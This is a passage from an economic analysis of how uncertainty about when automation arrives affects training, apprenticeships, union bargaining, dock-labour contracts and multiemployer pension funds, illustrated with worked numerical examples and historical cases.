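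Closing courses too early could add to these losses. Machine translation is weaker in languages with little written material to train on, and those languages already have few specialists. Courts and hospitals need interpreters they can trust, and checking a machine's translation takes someone who could have translated the text. If a university dismisses the few people who can teach a rare language, replacing them may take years.

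Suppose a program for interpreters in a rare language loses 200,000 dollars a year, or 1 million over five years. There is an even chance that courts and hospitals will still need its graduates after that. If they do and the university has closed the program now, reopening it will cost 600,000 dollars, and the shortage of interpreters will cost the courts and hospitals 2.4 million. Closing therefore has an average combined cost of 1.5 million dollars, so it is better to keep the program open for 1 million. If the university knew in advance whether the graduates would be needed, it would keep the program open only in that case, and the average cost would fall to 500,000 dollars.

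But the university does not pay for the shortage. It would save money by closing the program and reopening it later, even if it knew that interpreters would still be needed. In that case a better forecast would not keep the program open unless the courts and hospitals, or a government, helped pay for it.

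## Manufacturing: slow adoption and employers who train

A factory that stops training machinists may later run short of them itself, whereas a university that closes a translation program leaves courts and hospitals to deal with any shortage of interpreters. Manufacturers bear much of the cost of training, especially in Switzerland and Germany, where many young people learn a trade as paid apprentices. Swiss apprentices spend about three-quarters of their time at the firm and the rest at a vocational school (Lehnert, 2026).

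Robots have also been spreading through factories for decades. The International Federation of Robotics (2026) counted a record 5 million industrial robots in use in 2025, up 9 percent in a year. It estimates that there were about 500,000 in the early 1990s. Even after this growth, there are only 152 robots for every 10,000 manufacturing employees worldwide. American firms installed 38,000 robots in 2025, 11 percent more than the year before, but the car industry, the largest buyer, installed slightly fewer (International Federation of Robotics, *US Robot Industry Returns to Double Digit Growth*, 2026). Firms can use this long record to predict the overall pace fairly well, but not to predict when a machine will take over their own welding or polishing.

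### What an apprentice is worth to an employer

Suppose an apprentice costs a firm $10,000 a year for three years, after subtracting the value of the apprentice's work. Once qualified, the worker stays for ten years and is worth $6,000 a year more to the firm than an outside hire, who would have to learn its machines. Ignoring interest, the firm spends $30,000 and gets back $60,000. If machines take over the work two years after the apprentice qualifies, the firm gets back only $12,000 and loses $18,000.

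If early and late automation are equally likely, the firm gains an average of $6,000 per apprentice by training, so it should train. It should stop training if the chance of early automation rises above 62.5 percent. A firm that knew the date would train only when the skills would last, and would gain $15,000 on average. Not knowing the date therefore costs the firm $9,000 per apprentice.

Not training is also risky, because if the machines arrive late and other local firms have stopped training too, there may be no trained workers to hire. Suppose this shortage makes a trained worker worth $10,000 a year to the firm instead of $6,000. The firm then gains $70,000 by training if the machines arrive late and loses $10,000 if they arrive early, so it should train unless the chance of early automation is above 87.5 percent.

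But competitors will try to hire skilled workers when they are scarce. If half of all apprentices left as soon as they qualified, the firm's average gain at even odds would fall from $30,000 to zero. Each firm might then leave the training to others, even though all of them would be better off with more skilled workers.

Employers can change course more easily than apprentices can. A firm decides every year how many apprentices to take, so it can skip a year while it learns more about the machines. The sixteen-year-olds it turns away that year have to find something else.

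### Firms that expect machines

Gschwendt and Schilter (2026), in *Automation in the Wake of GenAI*, asked recruiters at more than 2,800 Swiss firms how the prospect of automation would change their training. The firms covered over 100 occupations, many of them outside manufacturing. The design, registered in advance as *The Effect of Automation on Firm-Based Training* (Gschwendt, Schilter and Wolter, 2024), called for each firm to consider three hypothetical findings from an internal analysis. In each, machines would take over 20, 40 or 60 percent of a specialist's tasks after two, four or six years without change. The firm would then say how this affected the number of apprentices it took on in the current year. A computer chose the scenarios at random, so differences in the answers should reflect the scenarios rather than the types of firm.

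Firms planned bigger cuts to training when automation would come sooner or cover more tasks. The cuts were also larger in routine occupations, in occupations more exposed to AI and at large firms. Most of the reduction came from firms expecting to need fewer specialists. Less than a third came from what Gschwendt and Schilter call erosion of the training pipeline, where firms train fewer people even though they still need specialists. One possible reason is that apprentices learn on simpler tasks, which machines may take over first. Erosion accounted for more of the reduction when machines would take over a large share of the tasks.

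The experiment measures how firms respond when they are told the date machines will arrive. It doesn't show how they behave when they don't know when automation will come. It does suggest that the date is worth knowing, since firms planned different cuts for different dates.

The stronger reaction of large firms is harder to explain. In the calculation above, firms that train at a loss and recover the money later have the most to lose from early automation, and they are more likely to be small. But the registered plan predicted bigger cuts at firms that profit from apprentices during training. Such firms may have little reason to keep apprentices if a machine can do the same work more cheaply. Small firms may also react less because a firm that takes one apprentice a year can't cut its intake by a fifth.

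German tax advisers reacted differently to news about automation. *Beliefs about Bots*, by Brüll, Mäurer and Rostam-Afschar, found that their firms underestimated how much of the work machines could do. Once corrected, the firms worried more about automation and intended to train more, but did not change their short-term hiring plans. The information they received was more like an exposure score than a date. Employers may find it hard to act on a warning without a date, although tax advice also differs from most apprentices' work in many other ways.

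### Robots and college enrollment

In *Automation and Human Capital Adjustment*, Di Giacomo and Lerch (2023) studied how robots affected education in local labor markets across the United States from 1993 to 2007, when employers added about 120,000 robots. Simply comparing places with many and few robots could mislead, because a booming region might both buy robots and attract students. They therefore used differences in robot adoption that local conditions did not cause. Such studies usually predict a region's robot adoption from its earlier mix of industries and how fast robots spread through each one.

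Di Giacomo and Lerch estimate that four people enrolled in college for every additional robot, mostly in community colleges, which offer two-year degrees. Graduates also shifted toward applied fields. People enrolled mainly because robots had reduced the factory work available, so they gave up less pay by going to college. In an earlier summary, Di Giacomo and Lerch had put the figure at five students per robot and placed more weight on the growing pay gap between graduates and other workers.

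This was a response to machines employers had already installed. Someone who enrolls because the local factory has stopped hiring may have no opinion about what robots will do in ten years.

*Training or Retiring?* also reports that robots already in use led to more training in local service industries but not in manufacturing, where more workers retired early. Early retirement could make the employer's problem worse, since experienced workers often teach the apprentices. Stoup argues in *Post-2011 Labor Market Shifts and the Decline of Community College Enrollment* that recessions, layoffs and automation no longer push people into community colleges as they once did.

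### The automation alarm of the 1960s

Americans had feared a much faster transformation of factories a generation earlier. In 1960, John F. Kennedy told union members in Michigan that factories were already making whole car engines "untouched by human hands" (*Remarks of Senator John F. Kennedy at the AFL-CIO Convention*, 1960). As president, he asked Congress in 1961 for a program to train or retrain several hundred thousand workers over four years (Conversable Economist, *Automation and Job Loss*, 2014). In 1962 he called full employment in an age of automation "the major domestic challenge". ITIF (2018) quotes this remark alongside similar warnings from 1927 and 1983.

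In 1964 the Ad Hoc Committee on the Triple Revolution argued that automation was a radical break from earlier mechanization, that technological change was accelerating and that high unemployment was the visible result, according to an essay in The New York Review of Books. Commentary's *Automation and the State* argued that mature industries such as cars and steel were unlikely to grow enough to replace the jobs they had shed. The economist Robert Solow, however, doubted in *Problems That Don't Worry Me* (1962) that there would be mass unemployment, even if automation did amount to a second industrial revolution.

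Congress set up the National Commission on Technology, Automation, and Economic Progress to investigate. Its members included Solow, the car workers' leader Walter Reuther and Thomas Watson Jr. of IBM. Its report, *Technology and the American Economy* (1966), concluded that technological change had sped up, but that no sharp break had occurred or was likely in the next decade. Output per hour in the private economy had grown by 3.2 percent a year since 1947, compared with 2 percent before, and farming accounted for part of the acceleration.

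The Commission blamed high unemployment on weak demand for goods and services. When the government stimulated demand, unemployment fell to 4.1 percent by the end of 1965, although machines kept improving. The least educated workers gained most. Among people with eight years of schooling or less, unemployment fell from 7.6 to 5.9 percent in 1965, which is evidence against the idea that automation had made them unemployable. The Commission summarized its view as "technology eliminates jobs, not work". It accepted that particular workers and towns would suffer, but Reuther and four other members complained that the report lacked urgency.

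The Commission's studies suggested that a major discovery could take 14 years to reach commercial use and perhaps another five to have a large economic effect. It therefore reasoned that any technology that would matter by 1976 should already be in an identifiable stage of commercial development. Official forecasters expected manufacturing jobs to rise from 17.3 million in 1964 to 19.7 million in 1975, assuming unemployment of only 3 percent.

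Manufacturing employment fell short of the forecast in 1975, a recession year, but it was still higher than in 1964 and did not peak until 1979. The American Interest's *Lessons from the First Automation Crisis* (2020) concludes that the mid-century thinkers were premature but at least partly right.

Someone who avoided factory work in 1962 because of the alarm about automation could have missed many good years. But an eighteen-year-old who took a factory job in 1966, reassured by the Commission, was only 31 when manufacturing employment peaked. Both imports and machines contributed to the later decline. Congress had asked the Commission to look ten years ahead, too short a period for someone choosing a career. The Commission's advice on schooling suited a longer horizon. It wanted most high school pupils to get a broad education and learn particular jobs from employers, who would then bear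 more of the risk that those skills would become obsolete.

### Humanoid robots in 2026

By the Commission's method, humanoid robots are now advanced enough to matter within a decade. Tesla has begun producing its Optimus robot in California and could ship some to customers in 2027 (Owens, 2026, *Tesla begins humanoid production in California*). Volvo is training humanoids at its factory in Ghent, Belgium, and plans for them to work alongside people next year (Dnistran, *Volvo Is Bringing Humanoid Robots Into Its Factories*). Toyota plans to use them in its plants around the world from 2028 (Youd, 2026, *Toyota to deploy humanoid robots at its global plants from 2028*). A Swiss or German apprentice who started a three-year course in 2026 will qualify in 2029, a year after Toyota plans to begin.

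These are dates for first use, and widespread use could come much later. Xiaomi's humanoids succeed 98 percent of the time at one station that fits nuts to car bodies, about one percentage point behind people, according to Gasgoo's *"Cyber Workers" Building Cars* (2026). If people succeed 99 percent of the time, the robots fail twice as often. At a second job, sorting console covers and folding bins, the robots succeed 90 percent of the time, so one attempt in ten may need a person's help. Carscoops' *Walking, Talking Factory Robots Are Here, But Humans Are Still Faster* (2026) reported in August that people were still faster.

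General-purpose robots may nevertheless make the history of industrial robots a poor guide to future adoption. Engineers usually have to design a workstation around a conventional robot arm, so automation proceeds task by task. If one humanoid can learn many tasks in a workplace built for people, a firm could automate several jobs soon after the first. But if reliability remains a problem for every new task, adoption could be as slow as before. An employer deciding how many apprentices to take in 2026 has to allow for both possibilities.

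### Does fear keep young people out of factories?

Employers who struggle to fill training places sometimes give reasons other than automation. One German company had eight of its 19 places empty in 2023, and its manager told The Irish Times (2023) that parents were pushing their children toward university. He was recruiting for building sites, which are harder to automate than factories.

More recently, German employers seem to have been the ones holding back. New apprenticeship contracts fell by 2.8 percent in 2025, to about 461,800, according to the metalworkers' union IG Metall (2026). Employers offered 4.6 percent fewer places, while demand from young people rose by 0.7 percent. IG Metall blames the economic crisis. These figures cover all industries, so applications to factories could still have fallen, but there is no sign that young people are turning away from vocational training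 in general. The Swiss teenagers who searched less for apprenticeships after ChatGPT's release turned away from office work much more than from routine manual work.

Pay, location and past layoffs could keep young people away from factory work even if they never thought about robots. A factory may be the only large employer in a town, so learning its trade also means counting on staying there. Someone whose parents lost factory jobs may expect more layoffs, whether from machines, imports or a recession. To isolate the effect of fear of automation, researchers would need to compare factories with similar pay, locations and layoff histories but different prospects of automation.

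Workers are less gloomy than the claim suggests. For *Automation from the Worker's Perspective*, an Amazon-sponsored study, Armstrong, Chen and colleagues (2024) surveyed more than 9,000 workers in nine countries in January 2024. More respondents expected new technology to improve their safety, autonomy and career prospects than expected it to harm them. On job security, optimists outnumbered pessimists in every country except the United States, where pessimists led by 5 percentage points. Respondents in all nine countries rated pay as the most important of four contributors to enjoying their work, ahead of safety and comfort, autonomy, and the chance to advance.

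About four-fifths of the respondents had office jobs, so the overall results are weak evidence about factories. Among people in physical jobs with frequent routine tasks and little problem-solving, pessimists outnumbered optimists by 7 percentage points on pay and 6 on job security. But office workers with similarly routine jobs were almost as pessimistic. People whose physical jobs combined routine tasks with frequent problem-solving were strongly optimistic, though there were only 242 of them. The respondents already had jobs, and their average age was at least 40 in every country, so their views may differ from those of teenagers choosing a trade. The survey also predates most of the recent announcements about humanoid robots.

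Armstrong and colleagues then described an imaginary new technology to the workers. Those told they would get a bonus if it made them more productive viewed it slightly more favorably and expected it to improve their job security. Promising workers a say in how their employer used it did not improve their views, but they only read this promise in a description, which is much weaker than having a union contract that guarantees it.

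## Bargaining over machines that may or may not come

A union contract can turn an employer's promises about new technology into obligations. But the two sides have to agree on terms before they know when, or whether, the machines will arrive. Employers can use the possibility of machines to hold down pay. Strikes become more likely when each side knows things about the technology that the other doesn't. Contracts also run for a fixed number of years, so one can expire just before workers need its protection.

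### Lower pay before any machine arrives

Suppose a worker produces $60 of value an hour and could earn $20 elsewhere. If the employer has no alternative, the two have $40 to bargain over, and an even split gives the worker $40 an hour. Now suppose the employer could install a machine that earns it $10 an hour after costs. Hiring the worker leaves only $30 to share, so pay falls to $35. The employer still earns more with the worker, so it never buys the machine.

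This would happen even if everyone knew exactly what the machine could do, so it is not in itself a cost of uncertainty. The worker's loss is also the employer's gain. Uncertainty also lets the employer bluff, because workers may not know whether it has a machine that works.

In *Automation Threat and Wage Bargaining*, Arnoud (2019) found in US survey data that the threat of automation lowers pay even where employers have not automated. The effect was larger where unions were stronger, perhaps because union members earn more than they could elsewhere and so have more to lose. The threat also reduced the extra pay that comes with experience.

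Arnoud's evidence is limited because his index measures how easily machines could do each occupation, not when they might, and the same occupations may have suffered from imports or weak demand. He originally planned a sharper test. *Automation threat and wage bargaining* (Washington Center for Equitable Growth, 2018) describes his plan to use British records that match workers to their employers, and to look at firms that had not yet automated.

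His result also seems to conflict with Cavounidis and colleagues' finding that earnings grew slightly faster in occupations at risk from computers. Both could be right, because newcomers can demand extra pay to enter a threatened occupation, while people who have spent years in it can't easily leave and have to accept less. The lower reward for experience fits this explanation.

Leduc and Liu (2024) built an economy-wide model in which firms can automate jobs. In a boom, workers would normally win large pay rises, but the threat of automation grows and holds pay down, so unemployment swings more than pay does. In an earlier version, *Robots or Workers?*, they used this effect to help explain slow wage growth in the United States after the Great Recession. They also found that the option to automate encourages firms to create vacancies, so the threat may add jobs while lowering pay. The model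 matches national patterns, but other explanations might match them too. It also describes firms that can already adopt robots bargaining with individual job seekers, which is quite different from a union bargaining over a machine that may arrive in ten years.

Unions can resist some of this pressure. *Automation and occupational wage trends* estimates that earnings in highly routine American occupations might have kept pace with those in low-paid occupations from 1984 to 2015 if union coverage had not declined. But according to the paper, such gains may increasingly lead to job losses.

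### When disagreement helps and when it prevents a deal

Suppose a union wants a guarantee that no member will lose a job to machines. If machines arrive during the contract, the guarantee will cost the employer $100 million and be worth $80 million to the workers. Otherwise it costs nothing. The union puts the chance of machines at 60 percent, so it values the guarantee at $48 million. The employer puts the chance at 20 percent, so it expects a cost of $20 million. If the union gives up between $20 million and $48 million in pay, both sides think they have gained.

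If the beliefs are reversed, the union values the guarantee at only $16 million while the employer expects it to cost $60 million, so no price suits both. They also can't make a deal if they agree on the odds, because the guarantee would then cost the employer a quarter more than it is worth to the workers. The deal in the first case is a bet between two sides that disagree about the odds, and they would not make it if they both trusted the same forecast.

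Who starts with the guarantee also matters. Suppose old work rules already protect the jobs, and the employer wants to pay the union to give them up. A deal is then possible when the employer expects machines and the union doubts they will come. With beliefs reversed in this way, the union would sell the rules for $16 million and the employer would pay up to $60 million.

Employers often know more than unions about the machines they are testing, but they have a reason to mislead the unions. Suppose the right to automate is worth $50 million to an employer whose machines are nearly ready and $10 million to one whose machines are years away. The union can't tell which employer it faces and thinks the two equally likely. Either employer would pay $10 million. Only the first would pay $40 million, but the union asks for that much because it would get $20 million on average.

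Half the time the employer refuses, and a strike may follow even though both sides would have gained from a cheaper deal. The union can't simply lower its price after a refusal, because then employers with nearly finished machines would also refuse at first.

An employer may benefit from leaving workers unsure whether AI has replaced a colleague. *Artificial Intelligence in Team Dynamics* (2025) models a three-person team in which this is the best strategy for the employer, although the employer then has to pay two of the three more.

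### Selling the right to mechanize on the West Coast

By the 1950s, longshoremen on the US West Coast had won rules that required more labor than employers thought necessary. Eight men were assigned to the hold at each hatch of a ship, and four rested while the other four worked. Longshoremen had to move some cargo from one pallet to another before loading it. *An Analysis of the West Coast Longshoring Productivity Trends* (Keesling, 1979) reports that their union, the International Longshoremen's and Warehousemen's Union, informally decided in 1957 to let employers buy out such rules.

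Neither side knew what the rules were worth, so in 1959 they made a temporary deal. Employers paid $1.5 million into a fund and agreed to keep the workforce at its 1958 level, apart from normal departures, while the two sides spent up to a year working out how to share the gains from machines. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Wage Chronology Pacific Longshore Industry, 1934-65* (1966) describes this deal and the final settlement of October 1960.

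The Pacific Maritime Association's *Memorandum of Agreement on Mechanization and Modernization* (1960) let employers use labor-saving machines and smaller gangs in return for paying another $5 million a year for five and a half years. The payments went into a fund that paid for early retirement and guaranteed longshoremen a minimum weekly income if the new methods reduced their hours, but not if trade slumped. The agreement also prohibited layoffs due to automation. Employers paid the same amount whether mechanization was fast or slow. If it was so fast that the fund ran short, the longshoremen's benefits would be cut in proportion.

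Mechanization was slow at first. By Keesling's figures, cargo handled per hour rose 31 percent between 1960 and 1965, and growing trade kept the longshoremen busy. In 1966 the fund still held $13 million, which the union voted to pay out as bonuses of $1,200 each, according to FoundSF's *Mechanization on the Waterfront*, a local history. The next contract ran for five years and offered larger retirement payments but dropped the guarantee of weekly pay.

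Then containers spread. By 1973 longshoremen handled three and a half times as much cargo per hour as in 1960, and they worked only about half as many total hours as in 1966. They had given up the guarantee just before they needed it. In 1971 they began a strike that closed ports for 134 days, then the longest dock strike in American history. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Wage Chronology Pacific Longshore Workers, August 1969-July 1975*, the strike won fully registered longshoremen a guarantee of 36 hours' pay a week, though employers' liability was capped at $5.2 million a year.

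Keesling estimates that higher productivity had saved nearly $4.1 billion in labor costs by 1977. Employers had promised about $63.5 million to the mechanization funds in the two contracts of the 1960s. The union could probably have asked for much more if it had known how quickly containers would spread. But comparing the two figures exaggerates the union's mistake, because the savings also depended on employers' later investments, and much of the savings came after both contracts had expired.

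The union later granted employers a broader right. Since 2008 they have been able to automate West Coast terminals in return for better benefits, according to the Pacific Maritime Association (2025), which represents the employers. Automated equipment first reached the Port of Los Angeles in 2014. By 2023 only three of the 12 terminals in Los Angeles and Long Beach had automated to any degree, the UCLA Labor Center (2023) reports. In 2019 one operator, APM Terminals, agreed to delay further automation projects until at least July 2022 as part of a deal that included training for up to 900 workers, according to the Port of Los Angeles (2019).

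### Banning full automation on the East Coast

Dockworkers on the East and Gulf coasts belong to a different union, the International Longshoremen's Association, which has kept full automation out instead of selling the right to it. In October 2024 they went on strike for three days. Fortune (2025) reported that they returned to work after employers agreed to raise top pay from $39 to $63 an hour over six years, but the truce depended on reaching an agreement on automation by January 15. In November the employers' group, USMX (2024), complained that the union wanted to restrict technology that some ports had used for nearly two decades. The two sides settled shortly before the deadline.

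The contract, published by USMX, bans fully automated terminals and container-handling equipment until it expires in September 2030. It defines full automation as "devoid of human interaction". It also bans remotely operated ship-to-shore cranes and the use of AI for clerical work.

Employers can introduce other technology but must notify the union and negotiate locally for up to 120 days. If the two sides can't agree, a joint committee has 30 days to resolve the dispute before it goes to an arbitrator. The union can therefore delay a new yard crane but can't veto it. An employer that breaks the rules must pay $10,000 a day. Each newly installed yard crane must have its own operator while the terminal is serving both ships and trucks. At one terminal in New Jersey, employers could previously assign several cranes to one worker, according to Labor Notes' *Longshore Deal Secures New Automation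 Language and Big Pay Bump*.

It is hard to tell what the union gave up for these protections, since it also won a 62 percent pay rise. Without the ban, the pay rise might have been larger. FreightWaves' *ILA sends longshore contract to rank and file for approval* reports that the union's president, Harold Daggett, estimated the whole contract would cost employers $35 billion, up from $18 billion for the previous one. The employers got six years of labor peace and a way to keep adding partly automated cranes. Labor Notes reports that the Port of Virginia intends to add 36 to the 116 it already has.

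### Writers and actors

Hollywood's contracts regulate how studios use AI without predicting when it will be good enough to replace anyone. After long strikes in 2023, screenwriters won a contract that protected their credit and their work while allowing them to use AI voluntarily. The actors' contract requires studios to get a performer's informed consent before creating or using a digital replica of them, and generally to pay for it. Studios must also give the union notice and a chance to bargain before using entirely synthetic performers. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) describes these terms and notes that the writers' contract left open whether studios could train AI on their scripts.

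The writers returned to that question in 2026. Companies must now notify the union if they license writers' work to train a commercial AI system. The union can ask to discuss the license, including payment for writers, but this right is fairly weak because companies don't have to agree to pay. The Writers Guild of America's *Summary of the 2026 WGA MBA* (2026) reports that most minimum pay rates rise by 1.5 percent in the first year and 3 percent in each of the next three, and that companies will put an additional $280 million into the health fund. It doesn't show what, if anything, the writers gave up for the AI terms. KPBS's *Hollywood studios reach a tentative agreement with writers union* (2026) reports that the negotiations took less than a month, compared with a strike that lasted all summer in 2023.

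The actors also signed a four-year contract in 2026 without a strike, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Actors' union approves 4-year contract with studios and streamers* (2026). Producers may use AI performers only if they bring "significant additional value" compared with a live actor or that actor's digital double, and disputes can go to arbitration. *SAG-AFTRA Members Ratify Contract With AI Terms and Pension Merger* reports that the union expects this to limit AI performers to a handful of unusual cases. But the clause could weaken as the technology improves, because an AI performer that adds little in 2026 might add a good deal by 2029, and arbitrators would then have more reason to allow it.

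### Laws that require a human operator

A contract protects only the workers it covers, and most truck drivers don't belong to a union. The Teamsters have therefore campaigned for laws requiring a person in every autonomous truck. California's legislature passed such bills in 2023 and 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed both, and the union is now fighting the state's rules for autonomous trucks in court.

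A law would bind non-union carriers too, so they couldn't undercut unionized ones by removing the driver. The union also wouldn't have to give up pay to get it. Carriers and their customers would bear the cost, which would be small if driverless trucks never worked well and large if they soon became safe and cheap. Unlike a contract, a law without an end date stays in force until legislators change it.

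### Are bans too expensive?

Employers argue that restrictions on machines are a costly way to insure workers. USMX's *Port Modernization and Investment in Technology* (2024) says that most ports have no room to expand, so they can handle more cargo only by using their existing land more intensively. It cites a terminal that was limited to 775,000 containers until it installed modern cranes and nearly doubled its volume. Importers and consumers also lose if a ban prevents such gains, but they take no part in the negotiations.

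Employers add that automation can bring more work. The Pacific Maritime Association cites a study that found paid hours grew more than twice as much at automated West Coast terminals as at others between 2015 and 2021. But this may be partly because operators automated terminals where they already expected more cargo.

The International Longshoremen's Association (2026) replies that dockworkers have always adapted to technology, including containers, and that much of the current push for automation is meant to remove people, not to improve efficiency. It also disputes the productivity figures, arguing that many comparisons use ports that mainly move containers between ships and don't have to deal with trucks.

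That is a fair objection to some of the figures, but it doesn't answer the employers' main argument. If a machine is much better, compensating the displaced workers should cost less than keeping it out. In the earlier example, the guarantee cost the employer $100 million but benefited workers by only $80 million. If the machine isn't much better, employers have little reason to buy it, so the ban costs them little but protects few jobs.

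Some workers may value their jobs for more than the pay. For *The real cost of job automation isn't economic, it's identity*, Kass (2026), a former OpenAI executive, interviewed seven dockworkers after the 2024 strike. Five thought they could find good work outside the union, and four said community was the most important part of the job. Kass goes too far when he claims that the union wasn't asking for higher wages, and seven people is a tiny sample. But if many dockworkers feel the same way, a job guarantee could be worth more to them than the pay it protects, and perhaps more than it costs.

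### Contracts for an unknown date

A contingent clause, which takes effect only if a stated event occurs, can remove the need to agree on the odds. Suppose again that old work rules will cost the employer $100 million if machines arrive and are worth $80 million to workers. The employer offers to pay $90 million if the machines arrive, and nothing if they don't, in return for the right to use them. Each side ends up $10 million better off than under the old rules if the machines arrive, and no worse off if they don't, so both should accept whatever they believe about the timeline. But this works only for a union that already has such rules to give up. Workers without them would have to buy protection by accepting lower pay now, and whether that is worthwhile depends on the odds.

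East Coast dockworkers have had a clause of this kind since 1960. Employers pay a royalty of $1 for each ton of containerized cargo that union members don't pack or unpack, and the two sides added further royalties in the 1970s. The payments grew as container use grew, and employers would have owed very little if containers had failed, so nobody had to predict when containers would succeed.

Cargo is easy to weigh, but AI's share of a writer's or clerk's work would be harder to measure. The West Coast guarantee of 1960 required an even harder judgment, because it applied only when new methods caused hours to fall. Employers could blame a fall in hours on weak trade, and strong trade could hide the effect of machines.

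On the East Coast, the steps from notice to an arbitrator's decision can take about seven months, plus the hearing. Employers must complete these steps before buying the equipment, so workers also have the time it takes to deliver and install it. That is long enough to start retraining, but the notice comes too late to help someone who chose the job twenty years earlier.

A reopener lets the two sides renegotiate part of a contract before it expires. This is useful if they learn something new, but new information will usually favor one side, which will want to keep its advantage. The 1960 agreement allowed annual reviews of most subjects but excluded mechanization. Either side could request a review of the fund's purposes, at most twice and not in the first 18 months. These limits gave employers some certainty when they bought machines, but made it harder for the union to ask for more if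 mechanization sped up.

Shorter contracts reduce the chance that machines will arrive while the old terms still apply. If the chance is 10 percent a year, it is 47 percent over a six-year contract and 27 percent over a three-year one. But workers whose contract protects them from machines want it to be in force when the machines arrive, because otherwise they have to negotiate new protections with an employer that can already replace them. Frequent negotiations also create more opportunities for strikes. A short contract suits a union better if it mainly worries that it has sold the right to automate too cheaply, as the West Coast longshoremen did in the five-year contract they signed in 1966.

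## Pensions and retirement saving

Union contracts often cover pensions as well as pay. The West Coast longshoremen, for example, accepted machines partly in return for retirement payments. But a pension promise lasts far longer than a contract. A truck driver who joins a pension plan at 25 in 2026 may still be collecting benefits in the 2080s.

Many unionized workers in construction, trucking and other industries belong to multiemployer plans, to which two or more employers contribute under union contracts. Shapiro, an actuary, told Congress about research that found pooled plans cost 15 to 25 percent less than individual saving to provide retirement income. But each member's pension depends partly on how many other people keep working in the industry.

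### How a fund depends on future members

Unions and employers usually agree on a contribution for each hour worked, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *House Labor Subcommittee Issues Testimony From American Academy of Actuaries*. The fund's actuary estimates what the pensions already earned will cost and compares that with the fund's assets. The actuary also has to project future work, which the American Academy of Actuaries says is often measured in hours. The trustees can then judge whether the contributions will pay for new pensions and cover any shortfall on those already earned.

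If a fund has 10,000 members who each work 2,000 hours a year, and employers pay in $5 an hour, it collects $100 million a year. If membership falls by 3 percent a year, annual contributions will be down to about $74 million after ten years.

The fund loses less than $26 million a year, because fewer members also earn fewer new pensions. Suppose $4 of the $5 hourly contribution pays for the pensions that members earn that year, and $1 goes toward a $400 million shortfall from the past. Ignoring interest, a steady membership would pay off the shortfall in twenty years. But the shortfall doesn't shrink when the membership does, so a fund without one would be in much less danger. After ten years of decline, raising the same $20 million a year takes $1.36 an hour instead of $1.

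Membership can fall like this before machines displace anyone. If 5 percent of members retire or leave each year and new recruits replace only 2 percent, membership shrinks by 3 percent a year. Losing young recruits also makes new pensions more expensive. Money paid in for a 30-year-old has 25 more years to grow than money paid in for a 55-year-old, so at 5 percent interest the same pension costs about 3.4 times as much for the older worker. Threatened occupations tend to age, so the $4 may have to rise as well as the $1.

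All this follows from arithmetic. Nobody seems to have measured whether fear of automation has reduced any pension fund's contributions.

### Charging too much or too little

The trustees don't know how long their members will keep working. If all 10,000 work for another twenty years, $1 an hour is enough to pay off the shortfall. If machines take over all of the work in five years, paying it off takes $4 an hour.

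If the fund charges $1 an hour and the machines arrive in five years, it will have collected only $100 million and will still be $300 million short. Retirees may lose part of their pensions unless employers, the federal pension insurer or taxpayers make up the difference. If the fund charges $4 an hour and the machines don't arrive, it pays off the shortfall in five years and later members pay nothing toward it. By then the fund has charged $3 an hour more than necessary for the 10,000 hours each early member has worked. That comes to $30,000 per member, much of which they probably gave up in wages.

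Later members can also pay for earlier mistakes. *Multiemployer Pension Plan Reform Policy Issues* (2019), from MCAA, a trade association of mechanical contractors, describes seven plans for plumbers and pipefitters in which current workers contribute more than their predecessors did and earn smaller pensions.

Trustees can correct pension contributions that are too high more easily than ones that are too low. They can lower contributions or raise pensions later, at least for members who are still in the fund, but they can't easily collect money from employers that have closed. A fund with a shortfall therefore has a reason to collect more while it waits for news about automation, whereas someone considering an expensive training course may do well to wait before enrolling.

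But a higher charge makes union labor more expensive and could bankrupt a struggling employer. In 2011 the trustees of the Central States pension fund, which covers many American truckers, accepted a low rate of about $1.75 an hour from the trucking company YRC. About 12,000 workers lost nearly all their early retirement options, according to Teamsters for Democratic Union's *Central States Fund Report*.

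American law also requires an employer that leaves a plan to pay a share of the plan's shortfall. According to the American Academy of Actuaries, the yearly payments depend on the employer's past contribution rates and hours, and generally stop after twenty years. In May 2026 the Supreme Court ruled on when actuaries may choose the assumptions for this calculation. The law firm Haynes Boone (2026) reports that the assumptions must be reasonable and reflect the actuary's best estimate.

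A single best estimate doesn't help much when the possible dates are far apart. In the example, the average of five and twenty years is 12.5 years, which implies a charge of $1.60 an hour. If the machines arrive in year five, the fund is still $240 million short.

### What happened to the truckers' fund

The Central States pension fund lost most of its contributors for reasons other than automation. Its executive director, Thomas Nyhan, told Congress that a major reason was the deregulation of trucking in 1980, which increased competition and reduced profit margins. Only four of the fund's 50 largest employers in 1980 were still in business when he testified. The fund went from four active workers for every retired or inactive member in 1980 to nearly five retired or inactive members for every active worker by then.

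Active membership fell from 185,000 in 1999 to 77,000 in 2009, according to Teamsters for a Democratic Union, a reform group within the union. The decline averaged more than 8 percent a year, but 44,000 members left at once in December 2007, when the delivery company UPS withdrew.

The fund was also short of money to begin with. GAO (2018), which investigates federal programs for Congress, found that in 1982 the fund had less than half the money it needed, and that it had never been more than 75 percent funded. It therefore needed future contributions to pay for pensions that members had already earned. Poor investment returns made the shortfall worse.

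By May 2016 the fund had 59,234 active members and 204,115 retirees. It expected to take in $754 million that year from contributions and departing employers, and to pay out $2.8 billion in benefits, according to Transport Topics' *Central States Woes Continue, Pension Value Falls $500 Million*. To cover those benefits from contributions alone, employers would have had to pay about $47,000 for each active member, or nearly $24 for every hour of full-time work.

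Some of the remaining employers couldn't sell their businesses, because a buyer would have taken on pension debts larger than the company's assets. Transport Topics' *Financial Woes of Teamsters' Central States Pension Fund Hurt Employers, Too* describes two such companies in Wisconsin. The fund's trustees proposed cutting pensions by about half for retirees under 75, but the Treasury rejected the plan in May 2016, DC Velocity reported. Congress later created a rescue program that gave the fund about $36 billion, so taxpayers bore much of the loss.

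Automation could shrink a fund less harmfully than bankruptcies do, because a carrier that replaces its drivers with machines may become more profitable and be able to pay what it owes the fund. But if new companies with driverless trucks put the old carriers out of business, the fund would lose its contributors much as it did after deregulation.

### Pension forecasts and automation

PBGC, the federal agency that insures private pensions, projects the membership of multiemployer plans with the formula

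Δln(Nₜ) = α + βΔln(Nₜ₋₁) + εₜ.

Here Nₜ is the number of active members in year t, so the left side is roughly the percentage change in membership. The constant α represents a long-run trend, β is the part of last year's change that carries over, and εₜ is a random shock. PBGC used to set α at zero, so membership stayed level in the median projection.

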